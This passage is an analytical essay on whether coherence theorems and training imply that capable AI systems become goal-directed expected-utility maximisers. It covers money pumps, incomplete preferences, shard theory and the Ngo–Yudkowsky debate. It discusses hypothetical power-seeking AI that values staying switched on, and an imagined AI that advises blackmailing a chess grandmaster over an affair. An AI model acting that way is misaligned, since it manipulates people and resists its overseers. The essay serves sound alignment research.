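Ngo's argument is stronger. Physicists have Noether's theorem and excellent evidence that its premise is true. When the premise fails, energy need not be conserved. For example, a child on a swing gains energy with every push because the forces on the swing keep changing. To make the same kind of case about AI, Yudkowsky's defenders would need both a theorem about coherence and evidence that AI systems meet its conditions.

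### From comparison to test

Carnot himself compared heat driving an engine to falling water driving a mill, where a bigger drop yields more work. The comparison helped him see that the limit depends on the temperatures, but it also led him to assume that all the heat entering an engine comes out again, as water does from a mill. In fact, an engine turns some of its heat into work. He couldn't have discovered this by thinking harder about mills; it took experiments, notably those of James Joule in the 1840s.

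Yudkowsky's comparisons also suggest experiments. Researchers could test the cat comparison by changing a system's surroundings and seeing whether it still gets the same result. They could test the atmosphere comparison by checking whether more capable systems contradict themselves less. Developers could test the car comparison by leaving a skill out of training and seeing whether the system acquires it anyway.

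Something like this last test had already happened by 2021. According to Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI systems to need separate training in many specific domains, but GPT-3 turned out to be much more general. Ngo agreed that this supported Yudkowsky over Hanson. But he also saw that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent, and he took that as some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that such reasoning is closely tied to pursuing goals in the world.

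## Do the coherence theorems show that a capable agent must be coherent?

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that people cite most often in this debate. It concerns choices between lotteries, where a lottery is any option that leads to one or more outcomes with known probabilities. The modern version has four axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences. Suppose a woman is choosing between a week at the beach, a weekend's camping and staying at home.

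- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes the beach at least as much as camping, and camping at least as much as home, she likes the beach at least as much as home.
- *Independence*: if she prefers the beach to camping, she also prefers a raffle ticket for the beach to a ticket for camping, provided both tickets have the same chance of winning and the same consolation prize.
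- *Continuity*: if she prefers the beach to camping and camping to home, then some gamble between the beach and home is better than camping, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if someone could give every outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

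The woman's utilities come from her choices. We can set the utility of the beach at 1 and of home at 0, and offer her a choice between camping for certain and a gamble that gives her the beach with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. She goes camping if p is tiny, gambles if p is close to 1, and is indifferent somewhere in between. If she is indifferent at p = 0.6, camping has a utility of 0.6. If the same method gives a city break a utility of 0.8, she should prefer camping to a 70% chance of a city break and otherwise staying home, because 0.7 × 0.8 is 0.56. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding ten to each leaves all her choices the same.

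If the woman breaks an axiom, the theorem implies that no set of utilities fits her preferences. It doesn't imply that she loses money or anything else, so she may well reply that she has no reason to care. To show that she should care, someone has to show that she loses something by breaking the axiom.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The shopper who turned five apples into four is a simple case. She traded five apples for two oranges, so she must have valued an orange at two and a half apples or more. She then traded the two oranges for four apples, so she must have valued an orange at two apples or less. No single value for an orange fits both trades. If she started with twenty apples and kept repeating the two trades, she would have four left after sixteen rounds, too few to continue.

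In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky built a general argument on trades like these. In his example, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She buys two oranges for eight apples, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than if she had made no trades. Her strategy is "dominated", meaning another available strategy would have got her more of something she wants and no less of anything else.

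Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. Suppose Robert spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for one child but refuses to spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that would save three people. Buying the machine instead of the transplant would save two more lives and leave him with $900,000. Yudkowsky concluded that if Robert really is saving as many lives as possible, his choices must be consistent with some price per life, even if he would be horrified to name one. They may not match that price exactly when an option costs more than what is left of the budget.

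There is a separate money pump for agents that violate the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose the utility of nothing is 0, the utility of $1 million is 1 and the utility of $5 million is x. Preferring the certain $1 million requires 1 > 0.9x, so x must be less than 10/9. Preferring the 45% chance requires 0.45x > 0.5, so x must be more than 10/9. No value of x meets both conditions, so these preferences violate the independence axiom.

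Yudkowsky imagined exploiting such a person with a coin and a switch. The switch selects either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts on the certain million. If the coin lands heads, the person gets nothing. If it lands tails, they get whatever the switch selects. Before the toss, they are therefore choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch. Once the coin lands tails, they are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back.

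This works only on someone who changes course after the toss. A person who chooses among whole plans in advance and sticks to her choice pays one penny for the setting she wanted and then leaves the switch alone. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents that drop the axiom are neither irrational nor exploitable, and lists several established alternatives to expected utility theory without it.

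Yudkowsky thought that many theorems have the same form: if an agent isn't defeating its own aims in some particular way, we can describe its choices with probabilities and utilities. He compared these theorems to spotlights pointing at one structure, and said that no rival theory had nearly as many. He conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation and that his demonstrations weren't proofs. He considered the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument, but didn't know how to simplify it. Still, he thought that if a powerful AI went in circles too subtle for people to notice, it would look coherent to them.

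### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) reports checking the theorems that people cite. He found none that proves that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet the four axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
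| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but with the probabilities derived from the preferences | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | If a person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can find bets that she will accept and is sure to lose on overall | Any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

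Thornley traced the claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which he thought overlooked completeness.

A few years earlier, Wentworth had complained in a review posted under Yudkowsky's essay that critics kept attacking the wrong theorem. He wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't the main coherence theorem and may not be one at all. He considered Wald's and Savage's theorems better candidates, though he granted that they have problems too. One is Thornley's objection, which also applies to Wald's theorem.

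*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* proves that Savage's axioms can also conflict with avoiding dominated choices when there are infinitely many possibilities. Imagine a draw from all the whole numbers in which each number has a probability of zero. A ticket pays one dollar if the number is 1, half a dollar if it is 2, a third if it is 3, and so on. For any amount above zero, only finitely many numbers pay more than that amount, and together they have a probability of zero. The ticket's expected value is therefore zero, so an agent that maximises expected dollars won't care whether it has the ticket, even though the ticket pays something whatever number is drawn. This seems unlikely to lose a real agent much money, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that Savage's axioms just spell out what it takes to avoid dominated choices.

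Money pumps give some reason to think that an agent that violates the axioms will incur losses, but they are arguments and not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will behave. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four axioms in this way. He asks whether an otherwise rational agent that violates an axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. He aims to show what rationality requires, not to predict what AI systems will be like, and a developer can build a system that doesn't meet those requirements.

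### Does every behaviour count as coherent?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noticed that Alice's trades make sense if she dislikes fruit. Suppose each apple is worth −2 to her and each orange −7. Her three trades then raise her total from −23 to −21, then −18, then −17, so each trade leaves her better off.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had made the general point in 2018 that whatever an agent does, one can write down a utility function that it maximises. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect maximiser of expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. If that counts as coherent, then we can't infer anything about what a system will do from knowing that it is coherent, including whether it will try to take over the world.

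In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Wentworth called the claim that all behaviour maximises some utility function "wildly misleading". He said it is true only if we use a trivial notion of resources and outcomes, and that once we decide that apples are good and money is scarce, Alice really is wasting them. Shah agreed that the claim is misleading by itself and said his point was only that coherence arguments need some further assumption of this kind, so the two largely agreed.

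Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, gave a different answer in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepted that coherence doesn't logically exclude any behaviour, but thought it could still make some behaviour much more likely. She also thought that looking coherent from the outside isn't enough to make an agent coherent. Two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple is enjoying the view. In the other car, the man wants to climb a mountain, the woman wants to swim, and neither will let the other drive. Both cars are doing the same thing, but we should expect the quarrelling couple to drive off once they settle the matter.

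Grace's example was an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 a week to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The assistant may simply value talking to gym salesmen. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and keep his money, it has a reason to change, and anyone who can modify it has a reason to do so. Grace also expected coherent agents to have an advantage over incoherent ones in competition.

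She thought a reformed agent would usually be much like the old one but less wasteful. An agent that had traded anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. It probably wouldn't come to want one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated like riding a dolphin. She expected more coherent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, because waste gets in the way of reaching them.

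Shah replied in the comments on Grace's post that she had mistaken his target. He was objecting to people who assumed only that a system was superintelligent and concluded from the theorems that it must care about something. He doubted, for example, that GPT-3 cared about anything. He thought the argument did work for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. Grace suggested distinguishing weakly goal-directed systems, in which a drive toward outcomes sometimes affects decisions, from strongly goal-directed ones, which pursue goals consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence arguments give a weakly goal-directed system some reason to become strongly goal-directed, but can't show that a system will have goals in the first place. They also agreed that nobody knew how strong the resulting pressure is. Grace had pointed out that it hasn't made humans very coherent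 in hundreds of thousands of years.

Ngo's objection was more basic. He said he didn't know what it meant for weakly goal-directed systems to have reason to become expected utility maximisers. If preferences are just patterns in behaviour, Shah's objection applies again. If they are something inside the system, nobody has said what to look for. Ngo compared utility with health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

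Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, answered that a theorem about health points would be wonderful if it told doctors which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, and compared this to the way economists use utilities. But he said that a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. In his view, people who use utilities to reason about how to design an AI make the same mistake.

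Grace's argument works best where we can identify preferences independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. We can do this fairly well with the couple in the car, because we can ask them. The pressure Grace describes may be real for an AI system too, but nobody can calculate where it leads until researchers can identify the system's preferences in a similarly independent way.

### The egg and the wedding album

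Thornley's main objection was to completeness. People often pick one option without preferring it or being indifferent, so having to choose doesn't mean that an agent has complete preferences. Thornley's example was a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might not prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, as it would with one of two identical banknotes. It probably doesn't, in which case you have what he calls a preferential gap.

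A is the egg, A− is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. You prefer A to A−, but you have a gap between each of them and B. You start with A. A dealer offers you B for it, and since you don't prefer A, you may agree. He then offers you A− for B, and since you don't prefer B, you may agree. You now have the egg and are a dollar poorer.

Your preferences allow you to make both swaps but don't require it. Thornley suggested a rule that you never choose anything you like less than something you turned down earlier. You turned down A when you swapped the egg for the album. You like A− less than A, so you refuse the second swap and keep the album. Whatever you do at the start, you end with A or B, never A−. Refusing the second swap doesn't go against your preferences, because you never preferred A− to B.

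The rule could cause trouble if it forced you to take something you liked less than another available option. Thornley showed that this won't happen if your strict preferences are transitive, you know in advance what the dealer will offer, and you can predict your own later choices. Suppose that after turning down A you must choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because you like it less than A, so you must take Y, but you like Y even less than X. By transitivity you also like Y less than A, so both options were worse than A, and you would have known this before you gave up the egg. An agent that couldn't foresee this might well lose out, but Thornley would blame its ignorance and not its preferences.

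The rule requires an agent to remember what it gave up. Two people may both hold the album and be offered A−, but only the one who traded the egg for the album must refuse. A computer can easily keep such a record. Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so a critic who rejects completeness can't use those arguments to show that an agent must satisfy the other three axioms.

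### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth had once defended incomplete preferences himself. In "Why Subagents?" (2019), he imagined an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom. It won't swap either one for the other, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades, but no utility function over toppings describes it. You can picture it as a committee of two people, one who likes anchovies and one who likes mushrooms, who can each veto a swap.

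Four years later he changed his mind, and credited Soares with persuading him. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. The committee never loses what it has, but it can miss gains that both members want. Suppose tomorrow the committee will receive one of two equally likely offers. One is worth 3 to the anchovy lover and −1 to the mushroom lover, and the other is the reverse. Without an agreement, whichever member would lose from the offer will veto it, so both will get 0. If they sign a contract today to accept either offer, each can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Once they have signed, they choose like a single agent whose utility function is the sum of theirs.

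Wentworth and Lorell expected an agent with incomplete preferences to bind itself in this way until its important gaps had closed. They admitted they hadn't established which preferences it would end up with.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, rejected the claim that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies, and offered theorems to show that they can avoid these strategies without filling the gaps in their preferences. A commenter on the article replied that the proposal only moves the problem to the beginning, since the agent would fill its gaps when it starts rather than gradually as it makes choices.

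Both sides expect a capable agent to plan ahead and keep to its plans. After you have swapped the egg for the album, Thornley's rule makes you refuse A−, so someone who watched only your later choices would think you preferred the album to A−. The gap in your preferences was real, since you could have kept the egg, but it no longer affects this choice. This matters for safety because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they will accept being shut down. The proposal works only if particular gaps last as long as the system runs, and an agent may close those gaps while still avoiding exploitation.

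### Boxes, raffles and other puzzles

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, and argue that decision theory should allow for them, which has turned out to be difficult.

Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone tapes a dollar to the left-hand box. It seems obvious that you should take that box, because both have the same chance of holding the egg and only one comes with a dollar. But if you looked inside, you would be choosing either between the egg with a dollar and the album, or between the album with a dollar and the egg, and you would have no preference in either case. It is therefore unclear whether the left-hand box is better.

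In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody considers the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. He argues that any plausible theory that combines this principle with incomplete preferences violates transitivity, and so allows a money pump. This is a problem for Thornley, whose proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive. Thornley could respond by rejecting the principle and taking the dollar.

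It seems that if you prefer one raffle ticket to another, you must prefer at least one of its possible prizes to at least one of the other's. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman proved that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom when preferences have gaps and the range of options is rich enough, so an agent with such gaps has to give up one or the other. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), he asks whether a similar puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete.

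These puzzles make incomplete preferences seem harder to accept than Thornley's example of the egg and the album does, but they don't show that a capable AI system will have complete preferences. A person can be puzzled by the two boxes, take the dollar, and still run a successful business for decades.

### Who is doing the exploiting?

Adam Bales's paper "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" addresses the argument about AI as a whole. According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales rejects three claims the argument depends on: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley's rule is a reason to doubt the second claim, and Shah's twitching robot is a reason to doubt the third.

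The claim that AI will avoid exploitation is easy to exaggerate. A money pump shows that an agent would lose in some possible situation, which may never arise. People rarely meet someone who knows all their preferences and offers them the exact sequence of trades needed to exploit them. Checking one's preferences for every possible cycle also takes effort, and a sensible agent won't bother when the effort outweighs the loss it would prevent. We should therefore expect capable agents to remove the inconsistencies that cause large losses and leave many of the others alone. For example, a trading program that loses a cent on each of a million trades a day will get its owners' attention, but one with odd views about egg prices may never be corrected.

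### The thrifty bacterium

Incoherence can harm an agent even when nobody exploits it. A bacterium that wastes energy, for example, will grow more slowly than its neighbours. Wentworth was describing this kind of waste when he predicted to Ngo that a cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less.

The values are what make this a prediction about utility, and they need some care. Cells pay for many reactions with a molecule called ATP, which becomes ADP when they spend it. Suppose a cell spends one ATP to turn substance A into substance B, and then lets B turn back into A. If neither reaction loses value, then

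value(A) + value(ATP) ≤ value(B) + value(ADP)

value(B) ≤ value(A)

When we add the two lines together, the values of A and B cancel, which leaves the requirement that ADP be worth at least as much as ATP. We can conclude that the cell is wasteful only if we insist that ATP, the fresh fuel, is worth more than ADP, the spent fuel. If we accept any values at all, a suitable set always exists. Every reaction lowers free energy in the direction it runs on balance, so even the most wasteful cell passes the test if we value substances more the less free energy they have. This is an instance of Shah's objection. To test Wentworth's prediction, a biologist would have to decide beforehand that ATP is worth more than ADP.

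Wentworth expected exceptions. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a substance at a steady level or to react quickly, and he thought the simple version of his prediction would often fail for cells' signalling networks. If a biologist found a wasteful cycle, he would predict that it did something useful that nobody had noticed, but he said that if a careful search found no such use, that would be a very big strike against expected utility theory. The prediction can therefore fail, but only after a search, and people may disagree about whether the search was thorough enough.

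Biochemists have long known about such "futile cycles". In many cells, the signals that switch on one direction switch off the other, which is what Wentworth would expect. Some tissues do run wasteful cycles, and the waste sometimes has a use. Brown fat, for instance, burns fuel this way to keep mammals warm. But biologists knew these facts well before 2021, so they don't count as successful predictions. Nobody who replied to Wentworth reported a test of the general claim, and there seems to be no published test that assigns values across a cell's whole metabolism. Before the debate, Wentworth had said in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that he hoped some biologist would take up the idea.

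He also sketched a version with uncertainty. A cell that stores fat is in effect betting on its future surroundings. Suppose a unit of fat will be worth 10 in a famine and 2 in a time of plenty. If the cell stores fat as though it were worth 4, it is giving famine a weight of 25%, because 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The amount of sugar it stores should imply the same weight. If sugar implied 60% instead, the cell would be inconsistent by the standard of expected utility, and it could do better by storing more of one and less of the other.

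### Consistent about what?

If an AI system satisfied all four axioms, its choices would fit a single set of utilities and nobody could money-pump it, but we still wouldn't know what it wanted. There are six ways to rank three pizza toppings from best to worst and more than three million ways to rank ten, and every one of these rankings is safe from money pumps. Yudkowsky himself said that the theorem doesn't specify which things to value or how much.

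A system can satisfy the axioms whether it wants to cover the whole world in paperclips, wants above all to stay switched off, or cares more about not telling lies than about anything lies might achieve. The usual worry about power-seeking AI requires more specific preferences. They must be about how the world turns out, and be strong and ambitious enough that money, influence and staying switched on would help to satisfy them. The axioms allow such preferences but don't imply them. Whether a system acquires them depends on how people build and train it.

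## Does training a system to solve hard problems make it coherent?

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its skills by hand. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, give it a task, score the result and nudge each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, a vast number of times. It can produce any arrangement of weights that scores well, including one the developers may not understand. In their September 8 session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why this should favour strong general agents over other systems that might score just as well.

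Yudkowsky said it depends on how hard you optimise. Some problems are difficult because they contain lots of subproblems, and he thought an easy way to solve them all is to use "patterns which collectively have some coherence and overlap". Many kinds of search will find such patterns before they find a separate solution to every subproblem. Combined with what he and Soares said elsewhere, this gives an argument in five steps:

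1. Hard problems contain many subproblems.
2. A few overlapping patterns can solve them more cheaply than a separate trick for each.
3. Training therefore tends to find the overlapping patterns first.
4. Those patterns also work on problems that weren't in the training.
5. A system that can examine itself then removes the conflicts that training left behind.

### One map or 9,900 routes

Suppose a delivery robot serves 100 addresses. It could memorise a route from each address to every other, for a total of 100 × 99 = 9,900 routes, or it could learn a street map and one method of finding the shortest way. When a new customer signs up, the robot would have to memorise 200 more routes under the first approach, but only add one address to its map under the second. If the map shows a street in the wrong place, fixing it after one failed delivery can also improve hundreds of routes. Training should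 therefore favour the map once there are enough addresses, though with only three addresses, memorising all six routes would be easier.

The map also makes the robot more coherent. A robot that memorises routes may cross a bridge on its way to the baker, but take a long detour to avoid the same bridge on its way to the butcher next door. A robot with one map is unlikely to do this, because all its routes depend on the same belief about the bridge.

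Sharing knowledge and methods between tasks makes a system's methods consistent, but its goals may still change from one task to the next. Training also removes waste only when the waste lowers the score. If the score ignores fuel use, for example, a robot may keep driving down the same street twice. So the argument from overlapping patterns is convincing when tasks have a lot in common and the score penalizes waste, and much less convincing otherwise.

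### Handaxes and power stations

As evidence that such patterns generalise, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. Our ancestors had more children if they were good at things like chipping flint handaxes and scheming against their neighbours. He thought the same genes later enabled people to build nuclear power stations, although natural selection had never favoured that ability. He suggested that outwitting others requires a model of how they think, which people can also apply to themselves. The ability to reflect could therefore have evolved without any change in the environment or in what selection favoured.

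Ngo replied that humans evolved under unusual conditions. Genes carry very little knowledge, so every child has to relearn what its parents knew, which favours general learners. He called this the genomic bottleneck. Our ancestors also had to be active all day to survive, and he thought their social lives rewarded the pursuit of power. A network that learns mathematics is under none of these pressures. Yudkowsky agreed about the bottleneck and survival, but he didn't think they were enough to make AI safe.

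Ngo then suggested measuring how much extra reward an AI that designs nanomachines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at designing nanomachines. If modelling humans adds almost nothing, training would do little to teach it. Yudkowsky answered that humans didn't get their abilities by being rewarded for each one. Ngo thought this was true only because each generation of humans had to start learning again, and the discussion moved on.

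Ngo's measurement would be useful, but it could miss a skill that arises as a by-product of another. Human evolution shows that skills can arise this way, but not how often, since only one species has built a power station. Yudkowsky considered whether an AI might design nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, with specialised abilities and no general one. He noted that no animal has evolved to smelt iron for its claws, though that would be useful. But AI systems play chess and no animal does, so he didn't consider comparisons with animals a reliable guide to what AI can do.

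### Two kinds of water

Training may leave a system full of conflicts. Soares has complained that people misread him as predicting that any practical AI will be neatly organised around one goal. He expects the first minds humanity makes to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess", whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal tensions. By the time such a system becomes a superintelligence, he expects it to have resolved many of these tensions and to act as if it had a particular goal.

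A commenter on Soares's post gave the example of an AI that tries to make as much watery stuff as it can, and then discovers that there are two kinds. Ordinary water contains the common form of hydrogen, and heavy water contains a heavier form called deuterium. One part of the AI treats ordinary water as the real thing, and another part treats heavy water that way. The two parts may spend much of their time undoing each other's work. But the AI may also think about its values and conclude that it wanted heavy water all along, or decide to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water.

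Some made-up numbers show why the AI might stop fighting itself. Suppose it has 100 units of energy, and each part uses 40 of them to turn the other's water back. That leaves 20 for making water, 10 for each kind. If the two parts agree to stop, all 100 units can go into making water, and any split that gives each part more than 10 leaves both better off. This is the same kind of bargain as that between the anchovy lover and the mushroom lover. It removes the waste but doesn't determine the split, and the AI may go on wanting both kinds of water forever.

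The parts might also fight for full control. If one controls the AI on Mondays and Tuesdays and the other controls it for the rest of the week, each has a reason to disable the other. The commenter expected that one would often win or that they would agree to merge, and either outcome would make the AI more coherent.

The person who prompted the water example wasn't convinced. An AI that isn't sure what its goal means may avoid irreversible steps in case it learns more later. Water is also an easy case because chemists can tell the two kinds apart, while many goals refer to things without clear boundaries. An AI that wants humans to be happy has to decide what counts as a human, whether more dopamine makes a human happier, and whether a human with a larger brain could be happier still. If its answers keep changing as it learns, it may never settle on one fixed goal.

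### Pseudo-agents and crooked repairs

In 2022, Katja Grace used the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that act in many ways as if they had a goal without consistently maximising anything. She imagined an AI that tries to make a supermarket chain profitable. It makes strategic plans and forecasts the market, much as a good manager would. It doesn't invent a technology to control shoppers' brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way. Grace thought businesses might want systems like this, so the usefulness of goal-directed AI doesn't show that people will build maximisers.

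Grace also doubted that a pseudo-agent would necessarily become a maximiser by fixing its own inconsistencies. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas and bananas to oranges, is indifferent between oranges and pears, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She guessed that repairs like this are rarer than ones that help, but she didn't know.

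A capable system should eventually notice that it is still going in a circle, especially if it loses something each time round. So Grace's fruit example shows that a repair can look sensible and achieve nothing, but it doesn't show that reflection fails. For reflection to make a system coherent, the system has to be good enough at it to see how its preferences fit together as a whole. Yudkowsky thought humans are very poor at this.

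### Values that come and go

Shard theory, which the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, gives another reason to doubt that minds end up with one goal. It describes values as shards, which are influences on decisions that rewards strengthen or weaken. Each shard becomes active in certain situations. For example, a man may haggle over every penny at the market, then buy a round for the whole pub because his friends are there. On this view, the market and the pub activate different shards, and there needn't be a hidden utility function that explains both choices.

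The pseudonymous alignment writer DragonGod used shard theory to argue against what he called strong coherence, meaning behaviour that maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function. He noted that evolution selected mammals for passing on their genes, yet mammals don't pursue that as a goal. They play, fear things and love their young, and seem to value these for their own sake. He expected training to have the same effect on AI systems. He also thought Wentworth's committee was too tidy a model of people, because a person's preferences change over the years and carry different weights in different situations.

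This is good evidence that selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants many others, but weaker evidence about how well those wants fit together. A mother may love her children, her friends and her garden without valuing any of them for the sake of her genes, and still live an orderly life. DragonGod's argument is strongest against the idea of a single fixed goal, but choices can be consistent without one.

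In the comments, one reader predicted that a sufficiently intelligent shard agent would look at itself, think "what a mess", and rebuild itself around something like a utility function to get more of what it wants. DragonGod said this assumed what was in dispute. He told another commenter that he would not take a pill that turned him into a maximiser of a simple utility function, and asked whether the commenter would. An agent judges any change to itself by the values it already has. If those values include acting differently with friends than with strangers, it may see the pill as a loss.

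The pill is a slightly unfair test because it replaces a person's values with something simple. Someone could refuse it and still be glad to fix an inconsistency in his behavior, such as paying for a gym he never visits.

Another commenter replied that agents with changeable values could build a strongly coherent optimiser without changing themselves. He pointed out that humans are already building new kinds of AI. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design such an optimiser. People get capable systems only through search processes like gradient descent, and he didn't expect these to produce maximisers. The commenter thought one could always put a mind inside a loop that generates plans and scores them by a fixed goal, though he admitted that this would be inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea. If the commenter is right, shard theory could be correct about trained minds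 and still give little protection, because safety would also depend on nobody building such a loop.

### Capable people and coherent people

The writer 1a3orn noticed that people do different things to become capable than they do to become coherent. Someone might earn money, befriend powerful people or take a course to become more capable, but go for long walks, try unfamiliar ways of living or take psychedelic mushrooms to sort out conflicting desires. These activities can compete, because capability is mostly knowledge of the world while coherence requires knowledge of oneself, and a mind with limited time has to choose between them. 1a3orn added that people who seek complete inner harmony can spend their whole lives on it and accomplish nothing else.

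One reader objected that coherence is mostly about not undermining your own efforts. He thought that people who get a lot done are mostly coherent in this sense, and that the mushrooms aren't a good example of it. He and 1a3orn were partly talking about different things, because work can require coordinated actions without requiring inner harmony. A surgeon may be deeply unsure for years whether she wants to be a surgeon, but she still takes out the appendix before sewing up the patient.

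Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued more generally that the need for coherence comes from the task rather than the mind. A complicated task takes many actions, perhaps in several fields and over a long time. Anything that completes it must keep those actions aimed at the result, so the longer and more varied the task, the more the thing doing it will resemble an agent with that task as its goal. 1a3orn largely accepted this for whole processes but doubted that it applies to every mind that takes part in one.

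A newspaper's reporters, printers and owner may want different things, but deadlines and editors keep the process together and the paper comes out every morning. In an AI system, the weights are like the staff, and a run, in which the system works on one job with its instructions, notes and tools, is like an edition of the paper. Instructions and checks may keep a run firmly on course even if the same weights would pursue something quite different on another job. In that case, we could infer little from evidence that AI systems finish long projects about whether the weights have goals of their own.

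Ruthenis thought the weights would tend to become coherent as well, because only shards with long-term plans shape the long term, and these shards will try to control the others and bargain among themselves. 1a3orn replied that this is true only if the shards are what shapes the mind. In a network still being trained, the data and the rewards have far more influence, and they may strengthen short-term habits. Shards with grand plans may also provoke the rest to side against them. Ruthenis's argument should therefore apply more strongly to a system that runs for a long time and can change itself than to one that starts each job afresh with the same weights.

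### How much coherence does a task need?

Ngo made a similar point in the comments on Raemon's post. Raemon had argued that most plans likely to cure cancer involve acquiring resources, so an AI that searches for such a plan is dangerous. Ngo replaced curing cancer with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and he asked what makes the tasks in between more like one than the other.

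Ngo wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. He thought people were instead answering a question about what a brilliant, highly agentic AI would do, which might be alarming whatever the task. One commenter imagined asking such an AI how to beat a grandmaster. It replies that you should ask him how his trip to Madrid went, because he had an affair there and will lose on purpose once he realises that you know. Ngo agreed that highly agentic systems would do the tasks better. He claimed only that they are "not necessary to complete the task very well", so selection for doing a task well may not produce them.

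Ngo also pointed out that humans took over the world without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. He hoped that the first AI systems to do groundbreaking science would have the opposite strengths, and be relatively bad at taking over the world.

In reply to Raemon's post, Soares argued that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. A biologist who wanted to plan for every outcome of 30 successive experiments, each with two possible results, would need a plan with more than a billion branches. It is far easier to send someone who can think about each result as it comes in, so a useful plan for a hard task tends to contain a reasoner. Soares accepted that plans vary in how much reasoning they must contain, and that instructions for winning at chess might need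 much less than a full reasoner. But he hadn't yet found an act that could save the world with only shallow reactions.

This supports part of Yudkowsky's case, since new science does seem to require a system that adapts as it goes. But a system that chooses the next experiment needn't care about anything beyond the experiments. Ngo's scientist, which does excellent work for a few days and then forgets what it was doing, could handle many of those branches if people reminded it every week.

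Ngo expected such a system to stay forgetful if developers trained it only where a long attention span brought no benefit. Yudkowsky was less sure that the limit would hold. He remembered that researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and found that it also worked on about 4,000. That tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo, but a hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little. Yudkowsky said that a hundredfold increase wouldn't surprise him.

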